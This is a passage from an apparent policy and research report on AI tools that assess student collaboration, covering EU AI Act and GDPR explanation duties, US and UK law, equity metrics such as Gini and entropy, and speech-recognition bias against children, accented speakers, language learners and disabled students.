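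None of this gives a student reasons for a particular rating. Under Article 86, she can ask the school for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies only if the school based the decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the student considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, which include education and equal treatment. A tenth of one project grade may not be significant enough, so students rated by a high-risk tool do not necessarily have a right to an explanation.

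AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, expects the article to have limited practical impact, partly because the GDPR already contains an equivalent right. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer federation BEUC argues that an explanation must enable people to challenge the decision. BEUC is right that an explanation is of little use otherwise, but the article doesn't include that requirement.

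### Tone of voice and the ban on inferring emotions

Article 5 bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to both tools, whatever their risk category. Its wording, quoted in AI Laws' *Teaching without emotions*, doesn't specify what kind of data the system must use. According to the law firm CMS's summary, the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data. The Act defines biometric data broadly enough to include the physical and behavioural characteristics of a voice. Written text is not biometric data, and the guidelines give sentiment analysis of text as an example of what the ban doesn't cover.

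Suppose one of the students arguing about the sand says "whatever". Software that detects contempt in her pitch and timing is illegal in an Irish classroom. Under the Act's preamble, software may register that she raised her voice, but it may not infer from this that she was angry. On the Commission's reading, software may label "whatever" as negative emotion if it uses only a transcript, as the model that Wong and colleagues tested would tend to do. CLARA's score for emotional climate would also be permitted because it comes from a transcript.

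Because the distinction is between judging emotion from text and from voice, designers can follow a simple rule. They can transcribe the speech and keep the audio away from any model that judges emotion. A model that processes the recording directly is riskier, because its provider would have to show that tone of voice played no part in an emotional judgement, and the model's written reasons can't prove that. Judgements from text can still be unfair, since a text model can misclassify dialect as negative emotion.

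The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025. About a year after it took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced enforcement action under Article 5. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

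### Deadlines and tools already in use

The duties for high-risk education tools were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement covers the classification rules and the duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26.

Under the amended Article 111, the Act will apply to tools already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. The exemption covers a type and model of system, so a provider that sells one copy before the deadline can keep selling identical copies afterwards. Tools intended for public authorities, which should include those for most state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A tool for private schools could remain exempt indefinitely.

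AI products seldom stay unchanged for that long. A provider that changed the language model behind its ratings would find it hard to argue that the design was the same. A new colour scheme would clearly not count as a significant change. The regulation doesn't settle the cases in between, such as a revised definition of "respect" in the model's instructions.

The right to an explanation, in Article 86, is in a different chapter, and the amendment left its starting date at 2 August 2026. It will probably be of little use to students before December 2027, because the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk doesn't apply until then. The exemption for existing tools covers the whole Act except the bans in Article 5, so a student rated by an older, unchanged tool may have no right to an explanation even after December 2027.

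Some duties apply to both tools now. Providers and schools must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, although the amendment removed the requirement to ensure that this understanding is sufficient. According to the European Commission, since 2 August 2026 providers must also design systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with AI, which would cover a chat agent like CLARA's.

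The amendment also allows a provider or school to process sensitive data, such as students' ethnic origin, to check for bias if other data won't do, subject to strict security and deletion rules. The new article does not require such a check for the reflection tool.

### When a teacher's sign-off makes a decision human

The GDPR already applies to both tools, because a recording of an identifiable student's voice is personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A school can make such decisions only with explicit consent, under a law that authorises them, or where a contract makes them necessary. Consent is a weak basis in a school, since students can hardly refuse. Under the regulation's preamble, such decisions should not concern children. The reflection tool makes no decision about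 anyone, so Article 22 matters only for the grading tool.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A bank had refused someone a loan because of a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision, much as the grading tool's provider might argue that the teacher decides. The Court rejected SCHUFA's argument because accepting it would leave a gap in protection. The bank couldn't explain the score, and the bureau, which could, would not be responsible for a decision.

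The closest parallel in education is a collaboration rating on a transcript. If a university rejected applicants largely because their ratings were low, whoever produced the ratings could be responsible for an automated decision, even though the university did the rejecting. Within a single school, the school usually both commissions the score and awards the grade, so the main question is how much the teacher contributes to the grade.

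Under guidance that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, human review keeps a decision from counting as automated only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change it and considers all the relevant data. A token gesture doesn't count. A teacher who approves seven groups' ratings in a minute has made a token gesture, even if the dashboard records her name beside each one. A teacher who listens to the disputed part of the recording, asks the group what happened and then confirms the software's rating of 2 has made the decision herself, because she considered the evidence before agreeing.

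Real review takes time that the software was meant to save, since playing back seven half-hour recordings takes three and a half hours. A school could reasonably ask the teacher to check only selected passages, including any where the software is known to be unreliable, but neither the Court nor the guidance specifies how much checking is enough.

### What counts as a meaningful explanation

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people access to their data. When automated decision-making under Article 22 is involved, it also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice explained this phrase in February 2025, in a case about the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment, and the customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached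 that assessment.

The Court held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. For example, the filter group could be told that one more transcribed question would have raised the rating to a 3.

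A language model's explanation can be a clear paragraph about interruptions, but if it isn't faithful to the model's scoring, it doesn't describe the procedure actually applied. A list of SHAP values may be closer to the model's behaviour, but a twelve-year-old would find it about as hard to understand as a formula. A points table, or a design like AnalyticScore's with features students can recognise, has the best chance of meeting the requirements to be both faithful and understandable.

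The provider can't withhold information just by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the provider's interests against the student's. The Court prescribed the same procedure for information about other people, which matters when the evidence for one student's rating is a teammate's words.

The GDPR right is strongest when the teacher is least involved in the decision. If she really makes the decision herself, Article 22 does not apply, and the student may lose the right to learn about the software's logic. Article 86 of the AI Act can still give the student a right to an explanation, because it covers human decisions that rest on the output of a high-risk system. If the teacher relied on the quoted interruptions, they are part of her reasons, even if the model scored the group on something else.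 She would still need to explain the software's role accurately. "The AI suggested a 2, I listened to three passages and I agreed" is a better explanation than a long technical description of neural networks.

Different duties therefore call for different explanations:

| Duty | Who receives the explanation | What would probably meet it | What probably would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | School | Tested accuracy, known weak points and guidance on reading the scores | Reasons for one group's rating |
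| AI Act, Article 14 | Teacher overseeing the tool | Evidence she can check against the recording, with a way to override the score | A confident paragraph with no link to its evidence |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Students | A notice that the tool helps decide their grades | A notice that only the school's managers see |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Student whom the decision harms | What the tool contributed and what the teacher relied on | An accuracy figure for the whole system |
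| GDPR, Article 15 | Student subject to an automated decision | Which data counted, how, and what would have changed the result | A formula, or plausible reasons that played no part in the score |

### The United States and the United Kingdom

American federal law has no equivalent of Article 86, but the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) provides some of the same protection in schools that receive federal education funding. Parents can inspect their child's education records within 45 days of asking, and these rights pass to students at 18. Under the regulations, the school must respond to reasonable requests to explain and interpret those records. This could require it to explain what a score of 2 means, though probably not to reconstruct how a model arrived at it.

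Under FERPA, if a record covers several students, each family may see only the information about its own child. The girl who translated could probably check her own words but not the interruptions that lowered the group's rating. FERPA also lets parents ask the school to correct inaccurate records, but not contest a teacher's judgement that work deserved a low grade. Parents would therefore have a better case for correcting a stored transcript that left out a question than for changing the rating of 2. The school would get few such requests about the reflection tool if it deleted the recordings and kept only class totals.

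The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with looser rules. These generally permit significant automated decisions, unless they rely on especially sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. People must still be given information about the decision and be able to comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", and in judging this the organisation must consider how far profiling determined the result. An English school would therefore also have to consider whether a teacher who spends a minute on seven ratings is meaningfully involved.

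England's exam regulator, Ofqual, is stricter about the qualifications it oversees. In 2024 it confirmed that using AI as the sole marker doesn't comply with its rules. Those rules don't cover a collaboration rating that a school uses only in its own class grades.

### Professional testing standards

A tool can meet every duty to explain and still measure collaboration badly. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), a joint publication of three American professional associations, address that problem more directly. They aren't law, but test developers and American courts treat them as a benchmark for good practice.

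The testing standards' central requirement is evidence of validity for each intended use of a score. Evidence that the reflection tool helps classes discuss their work would therefore not justify using the same model's ratings for grades. Developers should also report the reliability of every score that people will interpret, so a dashboard with seven dimensions needs seven reliability figures. In CLARA, the experts' alpha for compatibility was negative, which is a good reason not to grade anyone on that dimension.

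Under the *Standards*, developers of automated scoring for complex responses should document what characterises responses at each score level and the theoretical and empirical basis for the algorithm. Agreement between the model and the raters is only part of that basis. A developer should also be able to describe what distinguishes a score of 2 from a 3 and why the difference matters for collaboration. When a testing programme releases scores, it should explain in simple language what the assessment covers, what the scores mean, how precise they are and how people should use them.

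These requirements are more about what a score means than how a single result was computed. An opaque model could meet them if there were thorough evidence of its validity, while a transparent points table could fail if it penalised any student who spoke for less than 5% of the time. The law leaves much of this to the provider. The AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, but a provider could report excellent agreement with raters whose idea of collaboration the students would reject.

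### Whether anyone must ask teachers or learners

None of these laws requires a provider to let teachers or students help define what a collaboration tool measures. Article 27 of the AI Act requires a public school, or a private one that provides a public service, to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The school must identify the groups the tool is likely to affect, the specific risks to them, the arrangements for human oversight and the ways to complain. Eduverse's text of the article contains no duty to consult those groups, and in similar cases the school may rely on an assessment the provider has already made. The Act's preamble only suggests that schools and other deployers could involve representatives of the people affected.

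Article 95 of the EU AI Act explicitly mentions participation in design, but only as something that voluntary codes of conduct might promote. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, but not to give them a say. This duty would matter to teachers if a tool also rated their performance.

The *Standards* have a similar gap. They recommend that developers include relevant groups of test takers in preliminary studies and have qualified experts review test content. A developer could do both by recording a diverse set of students and asking researchers what respectful collaboration looks like. The students would provide data, and teachers could take part only if the developer chose them as experts.

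The GDPR comes closest to imposing a binding duty to involve teachers and learners in designing the measures. A school must assess the impact of high-risk processing of personal data before it begins, and recording and rating children could easily count as high-risk. Under Article 35(9), the school must seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate". Those views are about the intended processing, and the school doesn't have to adopt them. It could comply by asking parents whether they object to a microphone on the table, without asking anyone whether interrupting a friend should be rated as disrespectful.

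## What an equitable measure of collaboration would measure

A low figure on a collaboration dashboard can come from an unfair group or from an unfair measure. In the water-filter group, the boy who wrote down the measurements and the girl who translated have the same low figure. The boy hardly spoke. If the two students arguing about the sand gave him no opening, the group treated him inequitably, and a good measure would show it. The girl's figure is low only because the software missed her questions in Spanish.

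Equity within a group means that members have a fair chance to contribute, be heard and learn. A school has to find out how the members treated each other to judge this. Measurement bias is systematic error that makes a measure less accurate, or less favourable, for some students than for others who behave the same way. To detect it, a school has to compare the software's results with a better record of the same session and see whose contributions the software missed.

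### How evenly a group shares its talk

Researchers often start with talk share, which is one member's turns, words or seconds of speech divided by the group's total. The unit matters because a student who says "yeah" thirty times has a large share of the turns but a small share of the words.

Two formulas turn the members' shares into a single number. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to describe inequality of income, adds up the gaps between members:

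G = (Σᵢ Σⱼ |pᵢ − pⱼ|) ÷ 2n

Here *n* is the number of members, pᵢ is member *i*'s share, and the shares add up to 1. Suppose four students have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the talk. The gaps between the six possible pairs are .10, .20, .30, .10, .20 and .10, which add up to 1.00. The formula counts each pair twice, so G is 2.00 ÷ 8, or 0.25. A Gini of 0 means equal shares, and the maximum for a group of four is 0.75.

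Normalised entropy measures how hard it would be to guess who is speaking at a random moment:

E = −(Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) ÷ ln n

For the same four students, this is 1.280 ÷ 1.386, or about 0.92, where 1 means equal shares and 0 means one person did all the talking.

| Shares of talk (%) | Gini | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0 | 1 |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| 33, 33, 33, 0 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
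| 100, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

A group can have an entropy of 0.92, which sounds close to perfect, even though one student spoke four times as much as another. The Gini coefficient can be the same, 0.25, for a group in which everyone spoke and a group in which one member said nothing, so a teacher can't rely on it to find silent students.

Neither number identifies the quietest member. If that is the student learning English in all seven groups, seven Gini coefficients won't reveal the pattern. EQUIP, a classroom observation tool designed by Reinholz and Shah, can reveal it by cross-tabulating features of classroom talk with students' gender, race and other characteristics. Reinholz and Shah chose features that observers can record with little interpretation. The tool now covers seven, including how long a student talks and whether the teacher asks "what", "how" or "why", according to WestEd's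 *EQUIP (Equity Quantified in Participation)*. Its equity ratio divides the share of contributions made by students with a given characteristic by their share of the class. If seven of 28 students are learning English and they make 30 of the class's 240 contributions, their equity ratio is 12.5% ÷ 25%, or 0.5.

Dean Hanton, a maths teacher in Michigan, used EQUIP on his whole-class discussions. He found that he was often asking his African American students only "what" questions, and that students in the middle of the room participated more. He planned whom to call on in the next lesson and moved some marginalised students to the middle. A single equity score would not have suggested either change.

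EQUIP's creators acknowledge that it does not show which distribution would be fair or capture how students perceive the class. A ratio of 1 is only a reference point, because students whom a class has ignored all term might need more than a proportional share for a while.

### Two groups with the same figures

Two groups of four students could both divide their talk 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. In both, the quietest member suggests putting cotton wool under the sand in their filter to stop it washing out. One group asks her how thick the layer should be, tests it and adds it. In the other group nobody answers, and five minutes later a louder student proposes cotton wool and gets the credit. Both groups have a Gini coefficient of 0.25 and a normalised entropy of 0.92, because these measure only how evenly the talk is divided.

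An equitable measure of collaboration would measure uptake, meaning whether others respond to a contribution and use it. Moffat, Fowler and Matz, in *Approaches to Evidencing Intra-Team Equity in Student Collaborative Design Decision-Making Interactions* (2023), tried to measure it in three teams of engineering students who were deciding how to clear snow from a driveway. Two researchers described how equitable each student team seemed. The research team then compared these descriptions with a hand-coded analysis and the output of two text-analysis programs. One program calculated "social impact", the degree to which teammates take up the content of a person's remarks.

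In one generally friendly team, the researchers noticed that the others sometimes overlooked and talked over one member. That member's low social impact score was consistent with this, but the other program, which counts types of words, gave the same person a high score for "clout", its measure of status and confidence. Sounding confident is evidently different from being listened to. In another team, two members had a new idea while a third was away talking to the instructor, and they waited for him before changing anything. The researchers could not decide whether this showed respect for consensus or deference to his authority.

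Social impact was one of the two measures that came closest to the researchers' own assessment of the teams. This result is encouraging, but it is based on three recordings, which the researchers chose for their sound quality and whose transcripts they corrected extensively. They would also like a measure that follows an idea through a conversation and records who had it first. Without one, a program could credit a louder student with someone else's idea.

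Counting interruptions adds evidence about who gets to finish speaking. The count should adjust for how often each person speaks, since being cut off in four of eight turns is worse than in four of forty. It should also distinguish interrupting to take over from interrupting to help a friend find a word. Overlapping speech was very common in the driveway discussions, and Moffat and colleagues concede they paid too little attention to how their transcripts represented it.

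Access to materials and tasks matters because students learn partly by doing. Lewis and Shah (2015), in *How Equity and Inequity Can Emerge in Pair Programming*, studied an eleven- or twelve-year-old they call Jason, who shared a computer with four different partners on a summer course. Every five minutes the students were supposed to swap roles between "driver", who had the keyboard and mouse, and "navigator", who gave directions. The researchers expected an equitable pair to split its talk, commands and questions roughly 50–50:

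| Jason's partner | Jason's share of turns | Jason's share of commands | Jason's share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaron | 37% | 7% | 63% |
| Peter | 35% | 18% | 65% |
| Samantha | 49% | 35% | 59% |
| Kim | 50% | 47% | 75% |

The researchers considered the pairs with Aaron and Peter much less equitable, and the figures for turns and commands are consistent with that judgement, but the figures for questions are not. Questions were split most unevenly in the pair with Kim, which was one of the more equitable pairs. The pairs differed in how questions were answered. Samantha and Kim explained things when Jason asked, whereas Aaron, when asked how he knew that an idea would work, replied "Trust me". A dashboard that counted questions would not have shown this difference.

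Jason's case also shows the limits of measuring access. He had the keyboard for long stretches with Aaron, but he spent much of that time carrying out instructions from Aaron, who gave 108 commands in 90 minutes. Lewis and Shah think the main cause was a wish to finish quickly, which they saw in both of the less equitable pairs. They could not rule out other explanations, such as the tasks, since Jason made games with Samantha and Kim, and drawings with Aaron and Peter.

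For longer projects, entropy can describe the variety of each student's work. Feng, Gibson and Gašević (2025), in *Analyzing Students' Emerging Roles Based on Quantity and Heterogeneity of Individual Contributions*, applied it to 21 Australian high-school students whose projects had dozens of subtasks of three types. A student who works on four subtasks of each type scores 1, and one who works on twelve of a single type scores 0. In the first project, the students whom teachers had made leaders worked on far more of the project than the others (a median of 0.755 against 0.178 on a weighted scale from 0 to 1), though the variety of their work was similar. In the second project, the leaders' work was also more varied. One student who had led the first project did little, and mostly one kind of work, after losing the role. If the measure shows unequal access, the cause may be how the teacher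 set up the groups. The measure also records only that a student worked on a subtask, so a minute's editing counts as much as a week's work.

Even together, these measures would leave out a good deal. *Formative Assessment of Equity and Inclusion in Student Teams* (Moffat et al., 2024) reviews 42 publications and identifies seven facets of team equity. Participation is only one of them, and others include power, a sense of ownership, and whether members feel safe enough to take a risk in front of the team. A student who keeps an idea to herself because she expects the others to laugh leaves nothing in the transcript for a program to analyse.

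### Building balance into a score

A designer who has measured balance must decide what to do with it. CPVis, the dashboard for university programming classes, makes it part of a group's score for collaboration. Zhang and colleagues define the score as

Quality = s̄ × (1 − CV), where CV = σ ÷ ē

Here s̄ is the average of the marks, from 1 to 5, that GPT-4o gives the group's code. The software also estimates each student's engagement from speaking time, how often they speak, their behaviours and their roles. Engagement has mean ē and standard deviation σ, so CV, the coefficient of variation, measures how unequal engagement was relative to the average.

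Zhang and colleagues compare two groups with almost identical code:

| Group | Code | Engagement of the three members | CV | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 4.11 | 10.515, 9.725, 4.575 | 0.32 | 2.80 |
| 20 | 4.14 | 10.06, 9.32, 8.62 | 0.06 | 3.88 |

The CVs here follow from the formula and produce the published quality scores. The paper prints 0.24 and 0.08, which don't.

Group 19 loses about a third of its score because one member was much less engaged. Even with perfect code it would have scored only 3.41, below Group 20. How much balance should count relative to good code is a value judgement, not something that can be determined from engagement data. The penalty also depends heavily on the formula. A group whose members' engagement was in the proportions 40, 30, 20 and 10 would keep 55% of its code mark under the CPVis formula, 75% if the designers had subtracted the Gini coefficient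 instead, and 92% if they had multiplied by normalised entropy.

Zhang and colleagues write that Group 20 did better because its engagement was both more balanced and higher, but their formula rewards only the balance. If all three members had been half as engaged, σ and ē would both have halved and the CV would have stayed the same. The formula therefore doesn't penalize a group whose members are equally disengaged, as long as their code is good.

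Teachers disagree about whether uneven contribution is a fault. Henderson, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Social Network Theory to Design a Teamwork Equity Dashboard*, showed six engineering instructors how evenly students had contributed to different tasks. One was pleased that each student seemed to be taking charge of a task, because "in industry, no one is ever contributing to all parts of the project equally". Another worried that students who specialise too early miss the chance to learn new skills. The second view makes more sense for twelve-year-olds, who are building a filter in order to learn. But CPVis applies its deduction without accounting for the kind of project, or for whether the least engaged student was writing tests while the others talked.

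### Three students the measures could misread

Each measure looks different when applied to a shy student, a student learning English, and a student who communicates mainly by gesture:

| Measure | Shy student | Student learning English | Student who communicates by gesture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk share, Gini and entropy | Low share, whether she is content to listen or the others shut her out | Low share if she needs time to form a sentence, and lower still if the software drops her first language | Almost no share |
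| Uptake | Can show that her few ideas mattered, though one or two remarks make an unstable score | May credit the friend who translates her idea | May credit the teammate who says "OK, gravel first" after she points |
| Interruption | Few interruptions, because she rarely starts to speak | May treat a pause in mid-sentence as the end of her turn, so that nobody seems to have cut her off | None, even if someone pushes her hand away |
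| Access to materials | Shows whether she builds and tests | Shows whether she does more than fetch and copy | Can record much of her contribution, if a camera or a person is watching |

Talk share is a poor measure for all three students. Moffat and colleagues point out that it cannot distinguish members who don't want to contribute from members who want to and can't. Rewarding equal shares puts pressure on the shy student to talk and on her teammates to make her talk. Uptake is fairer to her because it can count a remark that changed the design, but it is less fair to a student whose contributions appear in the transcript in someone else's words.

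Access to materials is the best of the four for the student who gestures, but recording it usually means filming children, which is more intrusive than recording their voices. A teacher could instead note twice in a lesson who is handling the filter. This measure would be rough, but it would at least include all three students.

### Whose speech the software gets wrong

A group can be fair and still look unfair if the software recognises some members' speech better than others'. Most speech recognisers are trained on working-age adults who speak fairly standard varieties of a language, according to *Back to Basics* (2026), an article on speech recognition for voice agents. Children have higher voices, less regular rhythm and more false starts.

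The gap for children varies with the setting. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) describes a system whose word error rate in preschool classrooms was 12% for adults and 18% for children aged three to five. In recordings from cameras that young children wore at home, the error rate for children's speech ranged from 21% to 111%. The rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors.

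Speech recognition accuracy also varies with accent and ethnicity among adults. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine recognisers on about 43,000 recordings of people reading sentences aloud. All nine had their highest error rate on Black Americans' speech. The most accurate model got 8.5% of their words wrong, against 2.8% for white speakers. Everyone in that comparison read the same sentences, so vocabulary and grammar cannot explain the gap. In group discussion, a dialect with its own words and grammar could widen it.

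A newer or larger model isn't always fairer. The largest version of Whisper that Ginjala and colleagues tested made more errors on Indian-accented English than the smallest (19.0% against 17.6%), largely because it inserted words that nobody had said. It turned a suggestion to "grow sea monkeys" into "go and see what happens". In a transcript of group work, an invented sentence like that could earn or lose a student credit for collaboration. The model that was fairest across accents on clean recordings became less fair in moderate noise, when its error rate for Indian accents rose from 7.8% to 11.3% and its rate for Canadian accents fell slightly. A provider's figures from a quiet room are therefore of little use in judging how fair a model will be in a class of 28.

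Students learning a language face similar errors. *Beyond Aggregate WER* (Kellert, Harish and colleagues, 2026) tested six transcription systems on online Spanish lessons for English speakers. The systems got between 23% and 54% of learners' words wrong, compared with 13% to 29% of instructors' words, and they had more trouble with turns that mixed the two languages than with turns in Spanish alone. The most accurate transcriber was the worst of three systems at identifying who was speaking, although the three were not all tested on the same recordings. A school that wants to measure participation could therefore buy the wrong product if it looks only at word errors.

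The same study shows that developers can reduce the gap. Training one system on less than 16 hours of corrected lessons lowered its error rate for learners from 39% to 24%. Adding larger collections of speech from other settings did not help further, so recordings of real group work are probably more useful than a large general archive.

Speech recognition errors can be severe enough to make an audio measure useless for disabled students. *Voice-Controlled Scratch for Children with (Motor) Disabilities* (2026) cites research in which dysarthria, which makes speech slurred or slow, reduced recognition accuracy to as little as 50–60%. The condition affects up to 78% of children with cerebral palsy. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) found that commercial systems may be adequate for mild dysarthria but get worse as it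 becomes more severe. The result for mild cases covers only utterances of three words or more, and much group talk is shorter. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) found higher error rates for children with more pronounced autism-related behaviours, both above and below the age of eight.

Preparing the audio can introduce errors before speech recognition begins. *Label-Free Role-Aware Segmentation of Classroom Recordings* (2026) tested software that keeps only the teacher's speech. In English lessons, this raised the error rate for teachers' words from 16.0% to 21.3%, and the software often deleted words such as "okay", "right" and "mhm". A similar filter for students would penalise those who encourage teammates mainly with such words.

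All these studies measure transcription. There is much less evidence on whether the labels for collaborative behaviour are equally accurate for different students. Even with a perfect transcript, the labels could be less accurate for some students than for others. For instance, one emotion model treated a Singaporean expression of surprise as negative.

### Twenty supportive remarks each

Suppose two students in a group each make 20 supportive remarks, such as "good idea, try it". The system detects 80% of the first student's remarks and 60% of the second's, perhaps because of the second student's accent, so it credits them with 16 and 12. The dashboard shows the first student as a third more supportive than the second, although they behaved alike. The system's overall detection rate of 70% doesn't show that it detects one student's remarks less often than the other's.

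To find it, people need to label a sample of remarks from the recordings rather than from the automatic transcripts, which may lack some of them. The provider can then make these comparisons between groups of students:

- the share of spoken words that the transcript gets wrong or leaves out, with short replies counted separately
- the share of turns that the software assigns to the wrong speaker
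- the share of real supportive remarks that it detects, here 80% and 60%
- the share of the remarks it credits as supportive that really were
- the final scores of students whom trained listeners judged to have behaved alike

Comparing only the final totals can be misleading. If the system also mistook four of the second student's other remarks for support, she would get 16 as well. But a quarter of her credit would be for support she didn't give, and feedback based on those remarks would make no sense to her.

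Providers should report the error rate for each group as well as the ratio between groups. Of the nine recognisers Ginjala and colleagues tested, one old model had the smallest relative gap between ethnic groups, but only because it did badly for everyone. It got 41.6% of Black speakers' words wrong, about five times as many as the most accurate model.

A single class is usually too small for these checks. With 20 remarks from each student, the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point difference runs from about −8 to 48 points, so chance could explain all of it. With 200 remarks each, the interval narrows to between 11 and 29 points, but the result still describes only two people. One student's accent can't be separated from her voice and her distance from the microphone, and hundreds of her remarks cannot show how the system treats other students with the same accent. Henderson and colleagues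 used an engineering course of 50 students for their dashboard. Two of the students were Black, and the researchers treat any pattern involving those two as exploratory. Publishing a result for a group of two would also come close to identifying them.

Providers can do this better than schools because they can combine data from many classes. They could also have students with different accents and disabilities read the same supportive remarks at a table in a noisy classroom. This would hold the words constant, as in Ginjala and colleagues' comparison, though reading aloud is easier to recognise than real group talk. A teacher with one class can't show that the tool is fair, but she can replay a few minutes for each student whose speech it is likely to miss.

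### Asking the students instead

Tandem, a platform from the University of Michigan, asks students how their teams are working, so it doesn't need speech recognition. It started in engineering courses, and by 2024 about 3,500 students a year were using it. Students complete a survey at the start of term and short team checks every week. Tandem alerts the instructor to worrying answers, which can also prompt a lesson for the team on a topic such as conflict or dividing tasks. Students also rate one another, usually at the end of term.

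The dashboard that Henderson and colleagues showed to instructors uses ratings of this kind. For each type of task, such as organising meetings, writing reports or building a prototype, it draws an arrow from one student to another if the first rated the second's contribution 4 or 5 out of 5. Density is the share of possible arrows that are present. A team of four has 12 possible arrows, so nine arrows give a density of 0.75. If the arrows for building the prototype all point to one student, the others may be missing the chance to learn how to build one, even if everyone's overall contribution looks equal. However, a team would have a density of 1 if its students gave each other 4s for everything out of politeness.

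Teammates can report a gesture or a silent afternoon's work that a microphone would miss, but they can also be prejudiced. Moffat and colleagues analysed ratings by more than 5,000 college students and found that women, white students and domestic students tended to receive higher ratings. Those gaps alone don't prove bias, because nobody had an independent record of how the students behaved. Stronger evidence came when Tandem changed its form so that students rated all their teammates on one question at a time, instead of rating one teammate at a time on every question. White and Asian students then gave higher ratings to teammates from minoritised groups. If the layout of a form can change the ratings, they can't depend only on behaviour. However, the gap between international and domestic students appeared to widen with the new form.

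Students' reports and audio measures fail in different ways:

| Difficulty | Students' reports | Audio measures |
|---|---|---|
| Work done silently or by gesture | Teammates can report it, if they noticed | The recording usually contains no trace of it |
| Bias | Comes from teammates' prejudices and the design of the form | Comes from recognisers, labels and the people who trained them |
| Fear of speaking openly | A student may hide that she feels excluded, because three teammates can easily guess who complained | Recording may make her talk less |
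| Missing data | Students skip surveys | Software drops quiet, noisy or mixed-language speech |
| Timing | Depends on memory of the past week or term | Covers each moment, but only while the recorder is on |
| Checking a disputed result | Nobody can replay what a teammate remembers | A teacher can replay the recording, if the school kept it |

A school could use both the audio analysis and students' own reports, but averaging them into one equity score would hide where they disagree, which is the most useful information. If the audio analysis indicates that a student's ideas shaped the filter but she reports that nobody listened to her, the teacher has a reason to talk to her. The software may have credited her with someone else's ideas, or the group may have used her suggestion without acknowledging that it was hers.

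## Why teachers and learners should help to define the measures

If the software finds that a student's idea shaped the filter but she says that nobody listened to her, someone has to decide what "being listened to" means. Someone also has to decide whether translating for a teammate counts as a contribution and how many points to deduct for an interruption. Researchers and developers usually make these decisions. The four arguments for sharing them with teachers and students concern validity, fairness, legitimacy and use, and a school can accept some and reject others. Most of the evidence comes from university students who helped to write marking criteria for coursework such as posters and presentations, not from ratings of collaboration.

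### Knowing what behaviour means

The argument from validity has three premises:

- A measure of collaboration treats certain behaviour as evidence of a construct, for example interruptions as evidence of disrespect.
- What the behaviour is evidence of depends on the setting.
- People in that setting know things about it that outsiders don't.

If these claims are true, developers who leave out teachers and learners will misread behaviour they could have understood. A model labelled an eighth-grader's anger at a division problem as off-task, but the student, Ximena, knew that she had been talking about maths.

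CLARA's seven dimensions of collaboration allow a broader test because they started from students' accounts. In *Designing Analytics for Collaboration Literacy and Student Empowerment*, Worsley, Anderson and colleagues (2021) surveyed 131 students at a private American university, 87 of whom finished. Six questions required written answers on topics such as what makes a collaboration good or bad, how students deal with poor experiences, and what advice they would give a high-school student.

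Four researchers sorted the 567 answers. They first tried software that looks for common words and topics, but its results weren't specific enough. They then read the answers for key ideas and proposed five categories: content, context, climate, communication and contribution. After coding ten answers together, they merged climate into communication, replaced content with "constructive", and added compatibility and conflict resolution. Each of them coded 300 answers, and the team then made climate a separate category again and shortened "conflict resolution" to "conflict". They kept revising the labels until all four agreed on every answer. Most answers received more than one label:

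| Dimension | Share of answers | How earlier research had treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | 50% | Studied more than any other dimension, through talk, turns and attention |
| Contribution | 43% | A main concern of software that analyses collaboration |
| Constructive | 35% | Often studied as progress towards a product or learning goal |
| Context | 26% | Studied in varied places, but seldom in ones that students chose |
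| Climate | 22% | Sometimes estimated from wristband sensors or the emotional tone of words |
| Compatibility | 20% | Not a main topic, as far as Worsley and colleagues knew |
| Conflict | 15% | Researchers could detect it, but tools seldom reported it or helped to resolve it |

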